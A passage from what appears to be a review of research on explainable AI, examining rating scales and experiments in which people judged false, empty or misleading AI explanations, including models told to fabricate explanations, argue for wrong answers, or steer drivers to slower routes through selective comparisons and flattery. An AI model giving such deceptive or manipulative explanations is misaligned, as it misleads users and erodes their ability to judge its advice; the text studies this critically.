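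Defenders of averaging point out that totals over many items have finer gradations than a single answer, and that in practice most conclusions stay the same when the scale is renumbered. Renumbering that preserves the order cannot reverse a comparison between two letters if one letter's share of readers at or above each point on the scale is at least as large as the other's. Letters A and B don't meet this condition, because A has more readers at 3 or above and B has more at 5. Researchers can also use statistical models designed for ordered categories, or analyse the data in more than one way, as Domnich and colleagues did when they predicted satisfaction both as a number and as a category (low, medium or high).

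### Later scales

The System Causability Scale, from 2020, has ten items and borrows its format from a popular questionnaire about how easy products are to use. It comes closer to measuring accuracy than Hoffman's scale does. One item states that the data included all the relevant known causal factors, and another that the user found no inconsistencies between explanations. A doctor might be able to judge whether a diagnostic system had considered the right symptoms. But the data can include a factor that the system ignores, and false explanations can be consistent with each other.

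Attanasio and Mortezapour (2025), in *Quality of explanation of xAI from the prespective of Italian end-users*, translated the scale into Italian and asked 15 experts to rate its items. They scored the ratings with Lawshe's original formula and a minimum of 0.49. They removed one item, about whether most people would learn to understand the explanations quickly, because it scored 0.08. They kept the item closest to the scale's name, about whether the explanations helped the user understand causality, with a reported score of 0.55. That score isn't possible with 15 raters, because 11 "essential" votes give 0.47 and 12 give 0.60. Some experts may have skipped the item, but if 11 of 15 found it essential, it fell below the minimum and should have been removed.

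Five students then thought aloud while they filled in the Italian version, which led to minor changes. Attanasio and Mortezapour report no alpha, and they advise caution because nobody has yet tested whether people give the same answers on different occasions.

Wijekoon, Wiratunga and colleagues (2024), in *XEQ Scale for Evaluating XAI Experience Quality*, tested their scale much more thoroughly. It has 18 items about a whole series of explanations, such as a conversation with a chatbot that recommends university courses. Thirteen experts helped select the items, and 238 people then rated either a good or a deliberately poor experience. Alpha was 0.956. When 35 students repeated the survey four weeks later, their two sets of scores correlated at 0.76.

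The good experiences averaged about 71 points out of 90 and the poor ones about 58, a clear difference between groups. One person's 18 answers were much less informative about which version that person had seen. A simple classifier trained to guess the version from such answers was right 63% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. The poor versions lacked variety and did not suit the user's questions or level of knowledge, but Wijekoon and colleagues did not make them false. The test therefore shows that people notice unhelpful explanations, but not whether they notice inaccurate ones.

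Some XEQ items could count against an honest explanation. Users give higher ratings if the experience helped them build trust in the system, or if it showed them that the system "performs well". An explanation that revealed the bail classifier's use of race should have lowered both ratings, while the explanation that hid it could have raised them. The corresponding items in Hoffman's scale avoid this problem because they concern whether users can tell how accurate the system is and when to trust it. An explanation that exposes a bad system can therefore still get the top score.

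### Several ratings, one general impression

Users may form one general impression of an explanation and repeat it on every item of a scale, even when the items cover different qualities such as detail, completeness and usefulness. Wijekoon and colleagues assigned the 18 XEQ items to four dimensions (learning, utility, fulfilment and engagement), but they found a single dominant factor behind all of them.

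Liedeker, Ell and colleagues (2026), in *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?*, found the same pattern with only five questions. A counterfactual explanation describes how an input would have to change for the system to give a different answer, as in "with an income of $45,000, the lender would have approved you". The researchers collected ratings of 85 such explanations from 167 people, for systems that classified mushrooms as edible or poisonous, estimated people's obesity level, or predicted heart disease. Participants used a four-point scale to rate whether the predicted class was accurate and whether the explanation was understandable, plausible, sufficiently detailed and satisfying.

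Alpha across the five questions was 0.88. Liedeker and colleagues then used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of ratings that captures the most variation. The first component captured 74.1% of the variation, compared with the roughly 20% expected if the questions had been unrelated. They concluded that the questions reflected one underlying notion of quality and averaged the ratings into a single score.

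That is a reasonable way to summarize opinions, but it mixes ratings of the system's answer with ratings of the explanation. When the two rise and fall together, people may be judging the answer to be right because they like the explanation, or disliking the explanation because they think the answer is wrong, and the correlations can't show which.

In *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations*, Naveed, Shajalal and colleagues (2026) tried to measure such qualities separately by using a different set of items for each. They asked 166 people to rate explanations of why a system had classified a product review as fake or genuine. The satisfaction and understandability scales had alphas of 0.86 and 0.88, so each was internally consistent. But the estimated correlation between the two qualities was 0.99, so the scales were measuring practically the same thing. Persuasiveness had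 a correlation of 0.87 with understandability, so people who found an explanation convincing generally also reported that they understood it. Only mental effort was weakly correlated with the other qualities, at 0.21 to 0.35.

Users can distinguish some qualities when a question is specific enough. Domnich and colleagues found three factors in participants' ratings. Feasibility, consistency, trust and fairness mostly went together, but understandability formed a separate factor. Their item for understandability concerned only whether the participant had understood the phrasing. They had also altered some explanations to cover a wide range of quality, which gave participants more differences to notice.

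People can disagree about an explanation even when each person's answers are consistent across questions. If one reader gives an explanation 5 on every item and another gives it 2 on every item, both are perfectly consistent, but they disagree on every item. Liedeker and colleagues found high alpha but low agreement between individual raters. Averaging over about 24 people per explanation helped, though agreement was still modest. The formula that links alpha to the number of items also applies to raters. Under this formula, if a single person's rating had a reliability of 0.05, the average of 24 ratings would have a reliability of 0.56.

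A more reliable average is a better estimate of what people think, but in this study people's accuracy ratings had little to do with how accurate the systems were. On test data, the mushroom classifier had an F1 score (a measure of correct classification with a maximum of 1) of 1.00, compared with 0.95 for obesity and 0.85 for heart disease. Yet the average accuracy ratings were almost the same, at 2.22, 2.14 and 2.25 respectively, on a scale from 1 ("definitely yes") to 4 ("definitely no"). Participants saw only 25 to 30 cases of each kind, and the systems may have been more or less accurate on those than on the full test data.

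## How people rate explanations known to be false or empty

The poor explanations that Wijekoon and colleagues tested were unhelpful but not false. Other researchers have asked people to rate explanations that the researchers knew were false, random or empty. In several of these experiments, people rated the bad explanations about as highly as the good ones. In others, they rated the bad ones clearly lower, mostly when they could see for themselves that something was wrong.

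### The same headlines, rated and ranked

In *Why Would You Suggest That?*, Sharma, Siu and colleagues (2024) asked 99 people to imagine they were news reporters looking for a headline. Each participant read a snippet of an article and then eleven suggestions, one at a time. Most came from GPT-3.5. Some were just a headline, while others included reasons for it. To produce false reasons, the researchers told the model to write a headline and then "a completely fake explanation" of its choice. One suggestion included no reasons, only a claim that the assistant had thought deeply and considered many possibilities.

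Participants rated every suggestion from 1 to 5 on three statements: "This response makes sense", "This response actively helps me decide on a final headline" and "I trust this assistant". They then ranked some of the same suggestions by trustworthiness, in groups of three or four. Everyone did this for two articles, which came to 66 ratings per person.

The ratings did not differ significantly between the types of suggestion on any of the three statements (*p* = 0.86 for making sense, 0.92 for usefulness and 0.60 for trust). Each participant rated each type twice, so a difference of half a point would very probably have shown up, though this doesn't prove that people valued all the types equally. When ranking the suggestions, however, participants placed the false explanations below the genuine ones, and the suggestion that only claimed deep thought below both. These differences were far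 too large to be chance (*p* below 10⁻⁷), except that it made no difference whether a genuine explanation came before or after the headline.

The same people, reading the same text, gave different results when rating and when ranking, partly because most of them agreed with most of the statements. The average rating was therefore close to 4, which left little room for a better explanation to stand out. A five-point scale is also coarse. A reader who would give the genuine explanation 4.3 and the false one 3.8 if the scale allowed fractions would round both to 4. If twenty readers felt the same way, the average ratings would be identical, even though all twenty would rank the genuine explanation first.

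The statement "I trust this assistant" also doesn't specify a standard for the rating. Some readers may compare the assistant with other chatbots and others with a human editor. A vague reason is easier to notice next to a specific one, and participants in this experiment could have compared each suggestion with the ones they remembered, so it is a little surprising that their ratings didn't differ.

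Finally, a ranking does not allow ties, so someone who trusts all four suggestions still has to put one last. If people had no preference, their orders would vary at random and cancel out, so a consistent order does reflect a shared preference. But it doesn't show how strong that preference is, or whether anyone distrusts the suggestion ranked last. Sharma and colleagues point out that people normally see one response at a time, so their everyday reactions are probably closer to the ratings.

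A preference for genuine explanations also does not show that people detected the false ones. GPT-3.5 may have written stranger text when told to make up an explanation, and readers could have rated it lower for that reason alone. Participants still preferred made-up explanations to none.

Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that the "genuine" explanations may also have been unfaithful. They could tell the model to lie about how it had chosen a headline, but they had no way to ensure that its other explanations were true. If both kinds of explanation misdescribed what the model did, people who rated them equally made no mistake. Palod and colleagues cite the experiment as a comparison of unfaithful explanations with genuine ones, but its design did not establish that the "genuine" explanations were faithful.

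### Empty reasons, from a copying machine to a diet app

Explanations that contain no information avoid this problem, because a researcher can tell they are empty just by reading them. The idea comes from a psychology experiment described in *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action* (Langer, Blank and Chanowitz, 1978). An experimenter approached 120 people who were about to use a copying machine at a university in New York and asked to go first, giving no reason, a real one ("because I'm in a rush") or an empty one ("because I have to make copies"). Langer and colleagues called the empty reason "placebic".

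When the experimenter had fewer pages to copy than the other person, 60% of people agreed when given no reason, 93% when given the empty reason and 94% when given the real one. The researchers suggested that people habitually grant small favours when someone gives a reason, without paying attention to the reason itself. When the experimenter had more pages, 24% agreed when given either no reason or the empty reason, compared with 42% when given the real one. Each of these groups had about 25 people, and the advantage of the real reason fell just short of statistical significance.

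Langer and colleagues measured whether people stepped aside, which doesn't show that they thought "I have to make copies" was a good reason. Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, applied the idea to AI and also asked people for ratings. Thirty people used a diet app to plan meals for an imaginary mother who wanted to lose weight. Ten saw no explanations, ten saw empty ones, such as "We need these details because they are necessary for the algorithm," and ten saw informative ones, which described how the algorithm used age, weight and height to calculate calories and nutritional values. The table shows how many people in each group agreed or strongly agreed with three of the questionnaire's statements.

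| Statement (the last two in paraphrase) | No explanation | Empty explanation | Informative explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The algorithm provides truthful information" | 3 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| I trust the algorithm and its recommendations | 2 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| I feel I have understood how it processed the data | 2 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

The first statement is unusual because it is directly about truth, and everyone who saw the empty explanations agreed with it. Eiband and colleagues ran no significance tests on such small groups, but Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts, gives a *p* of about 0.003 for the difference between 3 of 10 and 10 of 10. The difference between 10 of 10 and 8 of 10 could easily be chance, so the study can't show that empty explanations work as well as informative ones. All thirty participants also had a background in IT.

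The app had no working algorithm. Eiband and colleagues had chosen the meals in advance, so even the informative explanations described calculations that never took place. Some participants may have taken "truthful information" to mean the facts about the meals. But those who said they understood how the algorithm processed the data were mistaken, whichever explanation they read.

Later experiments with more people had similar results. Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Beyond Satisfaction*, found that people were as satisfied with empty explanations as with useful ones. *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025) notes that explanations can make a system seem less accurate when they contradict what users expect, which empty explanations do not do. The effect may not require human readers. Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Without Usefulness*, used language models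 in place of readers and found that adding an explanation raised the models' stated confidence, whatever the explanation contained.

### Explanations built around a random lyric

Unlike placebic explanations, the explanations tested in *My, my, how can I resist you?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2023) were false. The paper calls them bogus explanations, meaning that they sound plausible but have no connection to how the system works. Eighty people guessed whether old Eurovision songs had finished first or last, then saw predictions presented as an AI's. Half of them also saw explanations. There was no AI, and the researchers had set the predictions to be right half the time. To produce the explanations, they picked a random line from each song and told ChatGPT to write as if that line had influenced the prediction most.

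The results were mixed, and none of the differences was significant. On a trust questionnaire scored from −2 to 2, the median was −0.22 with explanations and −0.55 without, though only 31 people completed it. But people who saw explanations were more pessimistic about the AI's chances of picking the next winner, and slightly fewer ever switched to its answer (7 compared with 10).

The written comments are more informative. Of the 23 people who commented on the explanations' plausibility, ten called them plausible and only two called them implausible. Five more found them plausible but thought the AI had too little information. The researchers had said that the AI knew only the artist, country and lyrics, but nobody pointed out that some explanations praised the singer's delivery or the song's tempo.

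Song contests are a matter of taste, and most participants stuck to their first guess. *Explaining the Unexplainable* (2024) tested an unreliable system on a task that people could hardly judge for themselves. Among its 162 participants, those who saw potentially misleading explanations trusted the system significantly more than those who saw only its predictions.

### Arguments for wrong answers

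Researchers can also start from a question with a known correct answer and have a language model argue for a wrong one. In *LLM-Generated Black-box Explanations Can Be Adversarially Helpful* (2024), an early experiment of this kind, Ajwani, Javaji and colleagues took 500 commonsense questions and picked the second-best answer to each. They told three models, all long outdated, to convince an audience that this answer was definitely correct. Online workers rated how convincing the answer was as 1, 3 or 5, before and after reading the explanation.

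The average rating rose from 2.96 to 3.53 with GPT-4's explanations, but much less with Claude's (3.66 to 3.72) and GPT-3.5's (3.74 to 3.84). All three increases were statistically significant. The starting scores are puzzling because they range from 2.96 to 3.74, even though they are ratings of the same answers before anyone had read an explanation. That difference is larger than any of the three increases. The experiment also had no group that rated the answers twice without reading anything in between, so some of the increase may come from being asked again.

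Many of these answers were only slightly wrong. For example, "trouble" counted as a wrong answer to "What does the government sometimes have too much of?", though few people would call it false. The workers also rated GPT-4's explanations 4.68 out of 5 for factual correctness. That rating may have been right, because a model can argue for a wrong answer using only true statements if it leaves out the evidence against it. When Ajwani and colleagues had another model classify the explanations, it labeled 79 of 100 GPT-4 explanations as using selective evidence.

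Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026), in *When AI Persuades*, ran a more thorough experiment with a newer model, Llama-3.3-70B. They showed 205 people 40 exam questions each, with an AI's answer and explanation for every question. Thirty of the 40 answers were wrong. Participants rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 7 and gave the main reason for their rating. The researchers had first removed the explanations that another model rated least trustworthy, so the remaining arguments for wrong answers were more persuasive than a typical sample.

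Across all the questions, trust averaged 4.75 for right answers and 4.38 for wrong ones, a small but statistically clear difference. The paper describes trust in right and wrong answers as nearly identical, but that is true only of the roughly 65% of ratings that participants said they had based on the explanation, where the averages were 4.59 and 4.53. When participants said they had relied on their own knowledge, the averages were 5.76 and 4.47. Splitting the ratings this way probably makes the explanations look more effective than they were, because people who know an answer is wrong will tend to say they relied on their own knowledge, which removes their rating from the explanation group.

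The overall average also hides large differences between questions.

| Type of question | Trust in right answers | Trust in wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 4.98 | 3.69 |
| Hard | about 4.5 | 4.72 |
| Biology, medicine and health | 4.76 | 5.10 |
| Business and management | 4.56 | 5.07 |
| Mathematics and logic | 4.98 | 3.95 |
| Politics and history | 4.92 | 3.82 |
| Social sciences and law | 5.04 | 3.92 |

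People trusted wrong answers much less than right ones on easy questions, but slightly more than right ones on hard questions. Fan and colleagues explain the differences between subjects by calling medicine and business "fact-driven" and saying that people examine reasoning more strictly in fields like mathematics and law. But history is no less factual than biology. The medical and business questions may have been harder for these participants to check.

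Fan and colleagues also conclude that younger people, less educated people and people who already trusted AI were the most vulnerable, but their figures are less clear. Ratings of wrong answers hardly differed by education: participants with a master's degree or doctorate rated them 4.38 and 4.31, while those with less education rated them between 4.37 and 4.53. People aged 65 or over lowered their trust by a full point when the answer was wrong, but otherwise the gap between right and wrong answers did not grow steadily with age. Those who trusted AI most at the start rated wrong answers fairly high, at 4.6, but rated right answers 5.78. They were more trusting overall, but their ratings of right and wrong answers differed more than the average participant's did.

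Among explanation styles, citations and statistics also raised trust in nearly every subject, and a neutral tone generally worked better than flattery or sympathy. Across combinations of styles, average trust in wrong answers minus average trust in right ones ranged from −3.51 to +0.91. There were about 50 ratings of wrong answers for each of the 126 possible combinations, so the extremes are probably due in large part to chance. Explanations with equations or proofs appear among both the ten most persuasive combinations and the ten least persuasive.

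In this experiment, every wrong answer came with an argument for it, and every right answer came with a valid explanation. People who gave a low rating may therefore have recognized that the answer was wrong without finding any fault in the explanation. Separating the effect of the answer from that of the explanation would take at least one more group that saw the wrong answers without explanations.

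### When ratings do register a bad explanation

Ratings fall when readers can see that an explanation is faulty, either because it looks like nonsense or because it conflicts with something they already know. The easy exam questions are one example. Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert (2019) reported another in *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust in AI*, where the explanations were highlighted words. Participants (286 gave usable answers) first sorted 15 tweets into offensive and inoffensive, then saw how a classifier had labelled the same tweets. One group saw highlights on the four words in each tweet that had most influenced the classifier, another saw highlights on four random words, and a third saw no highlights.

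To confirm that the real and random highlights differed, the researchers gave the classifier only the highlighted words. For a classifier that was right 76% of the time, the real highlights always led to the same label as the full tweet, while the random ones did so 64% of the time. Participants' average trust, on a questionnaire with a maximum of 5, was 2.6 with real highlights and 2.2 with random ones. Their ratings of how well they understood the system were also lower with random highlights, at 2.9 compared with 3.8.

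Random highlights did not always lower trust. When the classifier was right 97% of the time, trust averaged 2.7 with either kind of highlight and 3.0 with none. When the classifier was almost always wrong, trust was about 2.0 with either kind or none. Papenmeier and colleagues suggest that the 76% classifier's three or four mistakes per set made people wary, and that the random highlights gave them no way to make sense of those mistakes.

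Random highlights often fall on words that could not make a tweet offensive, so people could reject them without knowing anything about the classifier. Papenmeier and colleagues left open whether people would also reject unfaithful highlights that looked sensible. Highlighting a swear word that the classifier had ignored would be a harder test.

People can also use their own knowledge to judge explanations about films. In *Faithful Path Language Modeling for Explainable Recommendation over Knowledge Graph*, Balloccu, Boratto and colleagues (2024) asked 164 people to rate explanations of film recommendations, such as one saying that two films share an actor. The researchers wrote the accurate explanations. The inaccurate ones came from a language model that sometimes invented connections, such as crediting an actor with a film he never made. On a scale from 1 to 3, accurate explanations averaged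 1.94 for satisfaction and 2.08 for trust, while inaccurate ones averaged 1.31 and 1.51. Clumsy wording by the model may explain some of this difference. Even so, people rated the inaccurate explanations as more transparent than a plain "because you watched" message (2.00 compared with 1.66).

Those figures come from participants who received no warning. Balloccu and colleagues told the rest that explanations might contain errors, and this group distinguished the two kinds less well. They rated their satisfaction at 1.79 for accurate explanations and 1.76 for inaccurate ones, but they still trusted the inaccurate ones less (1.39 compared with 1.72).

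The warning also seems to have made people worse at finding errors. The share who spotted the errors in inaccurate explanations fell from 33.3% without the warning to 13.3% with it, while the share who reported errors in accurate explanations rose from 10.7% to 22.0%. Warned participants were therefore more likely to object to an accurate explanation than to an inaccurate one. The paper gives no significance tests for these figures, so this reversal may be partly chance, but the figures are not evidence that a general warning helps.

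Readers can also give an accurate explanation a low rating. *A Multidisciplinary Survey and Framework for Design and Evaluation of Explainable AI* (2018) describes a controlled experiment in which people thought a system was more accurate when its explanations made sense to them, regardless of its actual accuracy. *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* (2023) adds that an explanation can lower trust by revealing a real problem, as when law students learned that the bail classifier used race.

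## Whether ratings predict what people do

The loan applicant who believed the refusal letter took on extra work because of it. A rating would have shown that she found the letter clear, but not what she did next. Researchers who study decisions made with AI therefore distinguish trust, the attitude people report, from reliance, acting on a system's advice. If the two rose and fell together, a short questionnaire could replace a much slower experiment on behaviour. Several research teams have measured both in the same people to test this.

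### How researchers score reliance

How often people follow an AI's advice is not very informative by itself, because following good advice is sensible. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments that also considered whether the advice was right. The simplest measures are over-reliance (accepting wrong advice) and under-reliance (rejecting correct advice). But someone who ignores the AI and happens to make the same mistake also counts as over-relying.

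Newer measures avoid this by having people answer once before they see the advice and again afterwards. Researchers then look only at the cases where the person and the AI disagreed:

- relative AI reliance: among cases where the person was wrong at first and the AI was right, the share in which the person switched to the right answer;
- relative self-reliance: among cases where the person was right at first and the AI was wrong, the share in which the person kept the right answer.

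Suppose a person starts out wrong on 20 questions that the AI gets right, and switches to the AI's answer on 18 of them. On 10 other questions she starts out right while the AI is wrong, and she keeps her answer on only 2. Her relative AI reliance is 90% and her relative self-reliance is 20%. She might well say that she trusts the system, and she does follow it, but she can hardly tell its good advice from its bad. So a person's trust could match her reliance perfectly even though the system regularly misleads her.

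### Judging the fat in a plate of food

In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) tested whether the explanations people rate highest also help them most. For each of 24 photographs of plates of food, the question was whether fat made up at least a certain percentage of the nutrients. The researchers scripted the AI's answers and explanations, with errors in six of the 24 cases.

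The AI's explanations were either example-based, showing four photographs of plates that the AI had supposedly classed as similar, or ingredient-based, listing the main ingredients it had supposedly recognized. Participants could spot errors by looking closely at the plate. One list included avocado and bacon when the plate held apples and beets, and one set of examples matched churros with chocolate to sweet potato fries with barbecue sauce.

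In the first online experiment, 183 people saw the AI's explanation and the plate's true fat content, and predicted what the AI would decide. In the second, 102 people decided whether the plate was over the limit. Of these, 65 saw the AI's advice with explanations, 19 saw the advice alone and 18 had no AI. Everyone who saw explanations saw both kinds, each for 12 plates.

| | Example-based | Ingredient-based |
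|---|---|---|
| Trust when predicting the AI's decision (1 to 5) | 3.55 | 3.40 |
| Trust when making their own decision (1 to 5) | 3.44 | 3.68 |
| Own decision correct when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Own decision correct when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

People who predicted the AI's decisions trusted it more with example-based explanations, while people who made their own decisions trusted it more with ingredient-based ones. Their stated preferences also reversed, with 62% preferring the examples in the first experiment and 63% preferring the ingredients in the second. Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments and got the same main results, so the reversal is unlikely to be due to chance. But the experiments differed in more than the task. Participants earned $5 in the second experiment instead of $2, the wording of the explanations changed slightly, and only the first group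 knew the true fat content.

The second experiment also showed that people could trust one explanation more than another but catch fewer errors with it. When the AI was wrong, participants answered correctly 48% of the time with ingredient lists, close to the 50% expected from guessing, and 63% of the time with examples.

Buçinca and colleagues concluded that ratings did not predict performance, which is true of the cases where the AI was wrong. Over all 24 plates, people did about equally well with either kind of explanation. An AI that made fewer mistakes could even have tipped the total towards the ingredient lists. If the AI is right in a share *a* of cases, the two kinds lead to equally many correct decisions when

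0.78*a* + 0.63(1 − *a*) = 0.81*a* + 0.48(1 − *a*)

The solution is *a* = 0.83. If the AI were more accurate than that, people would have given more right answers overall with the explanation they trusted more, assuming the difference between 78% and 81% is real (it was not statistically significant). They would still have missed more of the AI's errors with that explanation.

The trust ratings also matched accuracy in a simpler comparison. People who saw either kind of explanation trusted the AI more than people who saw only its advice (3.56 compared with 3.17), and they made more correct decisions (74% compared with 68%). A researcher who had only the trust ratings would have correctly concluded that explanations helped, but would have chosen the kind that hid more errors.

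### Asking whether the evidence was appropriate

After each plate in the first experiment, participants answered yes or no to the statement "The AI based its decision on appropriate examples/ingredients." This is closer to a question about accuracy than a trust rating is. When the evidence was wrong, participants still answered yes 47% of the time for examples and 50% of the time for ingredients.

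Across the experiment, people answered yes 83% of the time for examples and 79% for ingredients. If those averages cover all 24 plates and the evidence was wrong for six, then when the evidence was right, people said yes about 95% of the time for examples and 89% for ingredients. So they noticed many of the errors, but still said yes to about half of the wrong evidence.

Some of those answers may reflect the question's wording. Avocado and bacon are appropriate grounds for calling a plate fatty, even if this plate contains neither. The question "Are these ingredients on the plate?" would have been harder to misread.

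Buçinca and colleagues suspect that mental effort explains much of what they found. People who predicted the AI's decisions had to work through its explanations, and they rated the ingredient lists as more demanding (2.94 versus 2.79 out of 5). People who made their own decisions could skip that work and go along with the AI. They may also have taken the more demanding explanation as a sign of a more competent system. The experiments did not test this account directly.

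### The same task, spoken aloud

To learn why people preferred one explanation to the other, Buçinca and colleagues invited 11 people to a laboratory. The participants did the task from the second experiment, making their own decisions with the AI's advice, but thought aloud as they worked and had a short interview afterwards.

Their preferences matched those from the prediction task instead. Eight of the 11 preferred the example-based explanations, nine said they trusted them more and ten found them easier to understand. One participant said the similar pictures showed that the AI "had data backing it up". Another could see from the examples exactly why the AI had made its decision but trusted the ingredient lists more.

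The researchers believe that speaking aloud made people think more carefully about the explanations, as the prediction task had. If so, a common method for finding out how people use an explanation also changes how they use it. But these participants were mostly graduate students aged 23 to 29 in a laboratory, while the earlier participants were paid workers on a website. If the students shared the online workers' preferences, eight or more out of 11 would choose the examples only about 2% of the time. Chance probably doesn't explain the difference, but the people or the setting could have caused it. Randomly assigning people from one group to work aloud or in silence would test whether speaking aloud matters.

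The students' behavior also differed from their own accounts. Many said examples made errors easier to spot, but Buçinca and colleagues observed that the students agreed with the AI's wrong advice more often when it came with examples. The paper gives no counts for this observation, which is the opposite of the online result.

### Empty explanations and test scores

People may like an explanation without learning anything from it. Shymanski and colleagues examined this in two experiments published in 2025. Each compared placebic explanations, useful ones (which they call "actionable") and no explanation. Participants practised a task with an AI's help and then took a test without it.

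The first experiment, in *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*, taught two chess tactics: forks, in which one piece attacks two others at once, and pins, in which a piece cannot move without exposing a more valuable one. When a participant made a wrong move in practice, the program recommended a better one. The placebic group might read "This move is the most advantageous", while the useful version for the same puzzle was "This forks the king and rook with your pawn". Each test puzzle was then scored for speed and economy:

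score = 1 / √(number of moves × number of seconds)

The group with useful explanations had an average test score of 0.129, and the group with placebic explanations averaged 0.102, a statistically significant difference. The group without explanations averaged 0.110, which was not significantly different from the useful group's score. Someone who solved a puzzle in two moves would score 0.129 if they took 30 seconds and 0.102 if they took 48 seconds.

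The survey responses did not reflect this. The three groups did not differ significantly in their satisfaction with the practice or with the AI, and people who had read the useful explanations did not rate them as more helpful for understanding the puzzles.

The test analysis used only 208 of 371 attempts, because the researchers discarded puzzles that people had not finished, had spent more than five minutes on or had made more than ten mistakes in. Removing failures could have made a weak group look better, but the researchers removed almost the same share from each group (43% to 44%), so the filter probably did not create the difference.

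The second, larger experiment had 63 people in each group. Participants chose the age, from 62 to 70, at which imaginary Americans should start claiming Social Security (the state pension) to receive the most money over their lifetimes. After each practice case, everyone saw the best age. The placebic explanation only repeated that this age paid the most, while the useful one gave a reason, for example that a person with a long lifespan gains by waiting for higher monthly payments.

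In the test, people who had read useful explanations missed the best age by 2.52 years on average, compared with 3.05 years after placebic explanations and 2.87 after none. The difference between useful and placebic explanations was again significant, but those two groups were almost equally satisfied with the AI. An equivalence test, which checks whether two groups are similar, showed that any gap in satisfaction was smaller than half a point on the seven-point scale.

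Shymanski and colleagues also calculated the correlation between people's ratings and their test error. A negative correlation means that people who gave higher ratings tended to make smaller errors.

| Rating | Correlation with test error |
|---|---|
| Satisfaction with the practice | −0.39 |
| How much the explanations helped | −0.32 |
| Satisfaction with the AI | −0.07 |

Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that two measures have in common. Satisfaction with the practice therefore shared about 15% of its variation with test error, and satisfaction with the AI shared less than 1%.

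Even the stronger correlations may not mean that ratings predict performance. Participants filled in the survey after the test, which showed them their error and bonus payment after every answer. Anyone who had just done well had good reason to agree that "The practice section prepared me well for the test section." To find out whether satisfaction predicts performance, researchers would have to ask about it before the test.

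### False explanations of correct advice

An AI can also give the right answer for a wrong reason. Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Be Fooled*, asked 160 people to identify buildings as Art Nouveau, Art Deco or Georgian. One group had no AI. The other three received advice that was always correct from GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. One of these groups saw only the advice, one also saw a correct explanation, and one also saw an incorrect explanation that attributed features of another style to the building.

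| Help during the task | Correct with help | Trust in AI | Correct afterwards, without help |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.8% | 46.3% | 51.3% |
| Advice only | 87.9% | 44.7% | 65.4% |
| Advice and correct explanation | 92.5% | 48.8% | 72.5% |
| Advice and incorrect explanation | 86.0% | 47.1% | 63.3% |

The advice was always right, so participants who had it could make mistakes only by rejecting it. People with correct explanations rejected it for about 0.9 of their 12 buildings on average, and people with incorrect explanations for about 1.7, a significant difference. Participants could open a description of each style and compare it with the explanation, so some may have noticed that the incorrect explanations didn't match.

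Their trust ratings, from a questionnaire at the end, differed by less than two percentage points. Someone who saw only the questionnaire answers would have had little reason to suspect that one group's explanations were false. The group that never saw an AI gave similar ratings, so these items probably measured people's general attitude to AI more than their opinion of this system.

Spitzer and colleagues write in their abstract that incorrect explanations impaired people's ability to do the task afterwards. The evidence for this is weaker. The final scores of the two explanation groups did not differ significantly (*p* = 0.085), and much of the gap existed at the start. Subtracting each group's reported improvement (13.7 points with correct explanations, 11.2 with incorrect ones) from its final score shows that the group with correct explanations began about 7 points ahead. When participants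 described the three styles in writing, those who had seen incorrect explanations scored significantly lower than those who had seen advice alone, but not significantly lower than those who had seen correct explanations.

Cabitza, Fregosi and colleagues, in *Explanations considered harmful*, found a similar split between accuracy and confidence. They gave 19 logic puzzles to 22 master's students in AI, with answers and explanations from a simulated ChatGPT. Thirteen answers were right, but six of those came with misleading explanations. In one puzzle, the AI correctly chose "flowers" as the odd one out. It explained that the other words were colours, when the real reason was that they were names of flowers.

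Students solved significantly fewer puzzles when correct advice came with a misleading explanation than when it came with a good one. Their confidence in their own answers, rated from 1 to 4, did not differ significantly. The two sets contained different puzzles, but Cabitza and colleagues report that those with misleading explanations were easier, so difficulty is unlikely to account for the lower accuracy.

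They take the steady confidence as evidence that students did not realize the explanations were misleading. With 22 students, though, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate drop in confidence (*p* = 0.086). Students could also have noticed a bad explanation, rejected the advice because of it and felt sure of their own wrong answer. The questionnaire measured students' confidence in their answers but not in the explanations.

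### Talking people into a slower route

In the experiments with buildings and puzzles, bad explanations led people to reject good advice, but in *Rethinking Explainable AI*, Masters, Gallagher and colleagues (2025) used explanations to get people to accept bad advice. Fifty participants looked at maps with several routes, each marked with its travel time, and chose one. An AI agent then recommended a route, typically a longer one, and they chose again. As an example of why someone might want an agent to do this, the researchers imagined a shopkeeper who pays to have drivers sent past the shop.

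Four agents used different styles of explanation, none of which gave a real reason to prefer the route. One discussed road planning at length, truthfully but without useful information. Another compared its route only with slower ones and ignored those that were as good or better. A third recited general formulas about distance and speed, and the fourth flattered the driver's "discerning taste".

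Forty-four people (88%) changed their route at least once, but this figure overstates how persuasive the agents were because each person had several opportunities to switch. The long-winded agent and the one that used selective comparisons each succeeded a little over 43% of the time, compared with 15% for the agent that used formulas and 18% for the one that used flattery.

Another agent recommended a bad route without an explicit explanation and changed people's minds only 10.7% of the time. But it also ranked the routes by speed in a table, which made the faster ones easy to see. The difference between this agent and the others therefore combines the effects of removing the explanation and showing the facts clearly.

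At the end, participants chose which agent, if any, they would install in their car. Again, 88% chose one: 40% chose the long-winded agent, 38% the one with selective comparisons, 6% the one with formulas and 4% the one that used flattery. In this experiment, people's preferences did match their behaviour, but the two agents they preferred had most often persuaded them to take a worse route, and the most popular agent was also the most misleading.

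### Trust and reliance across people

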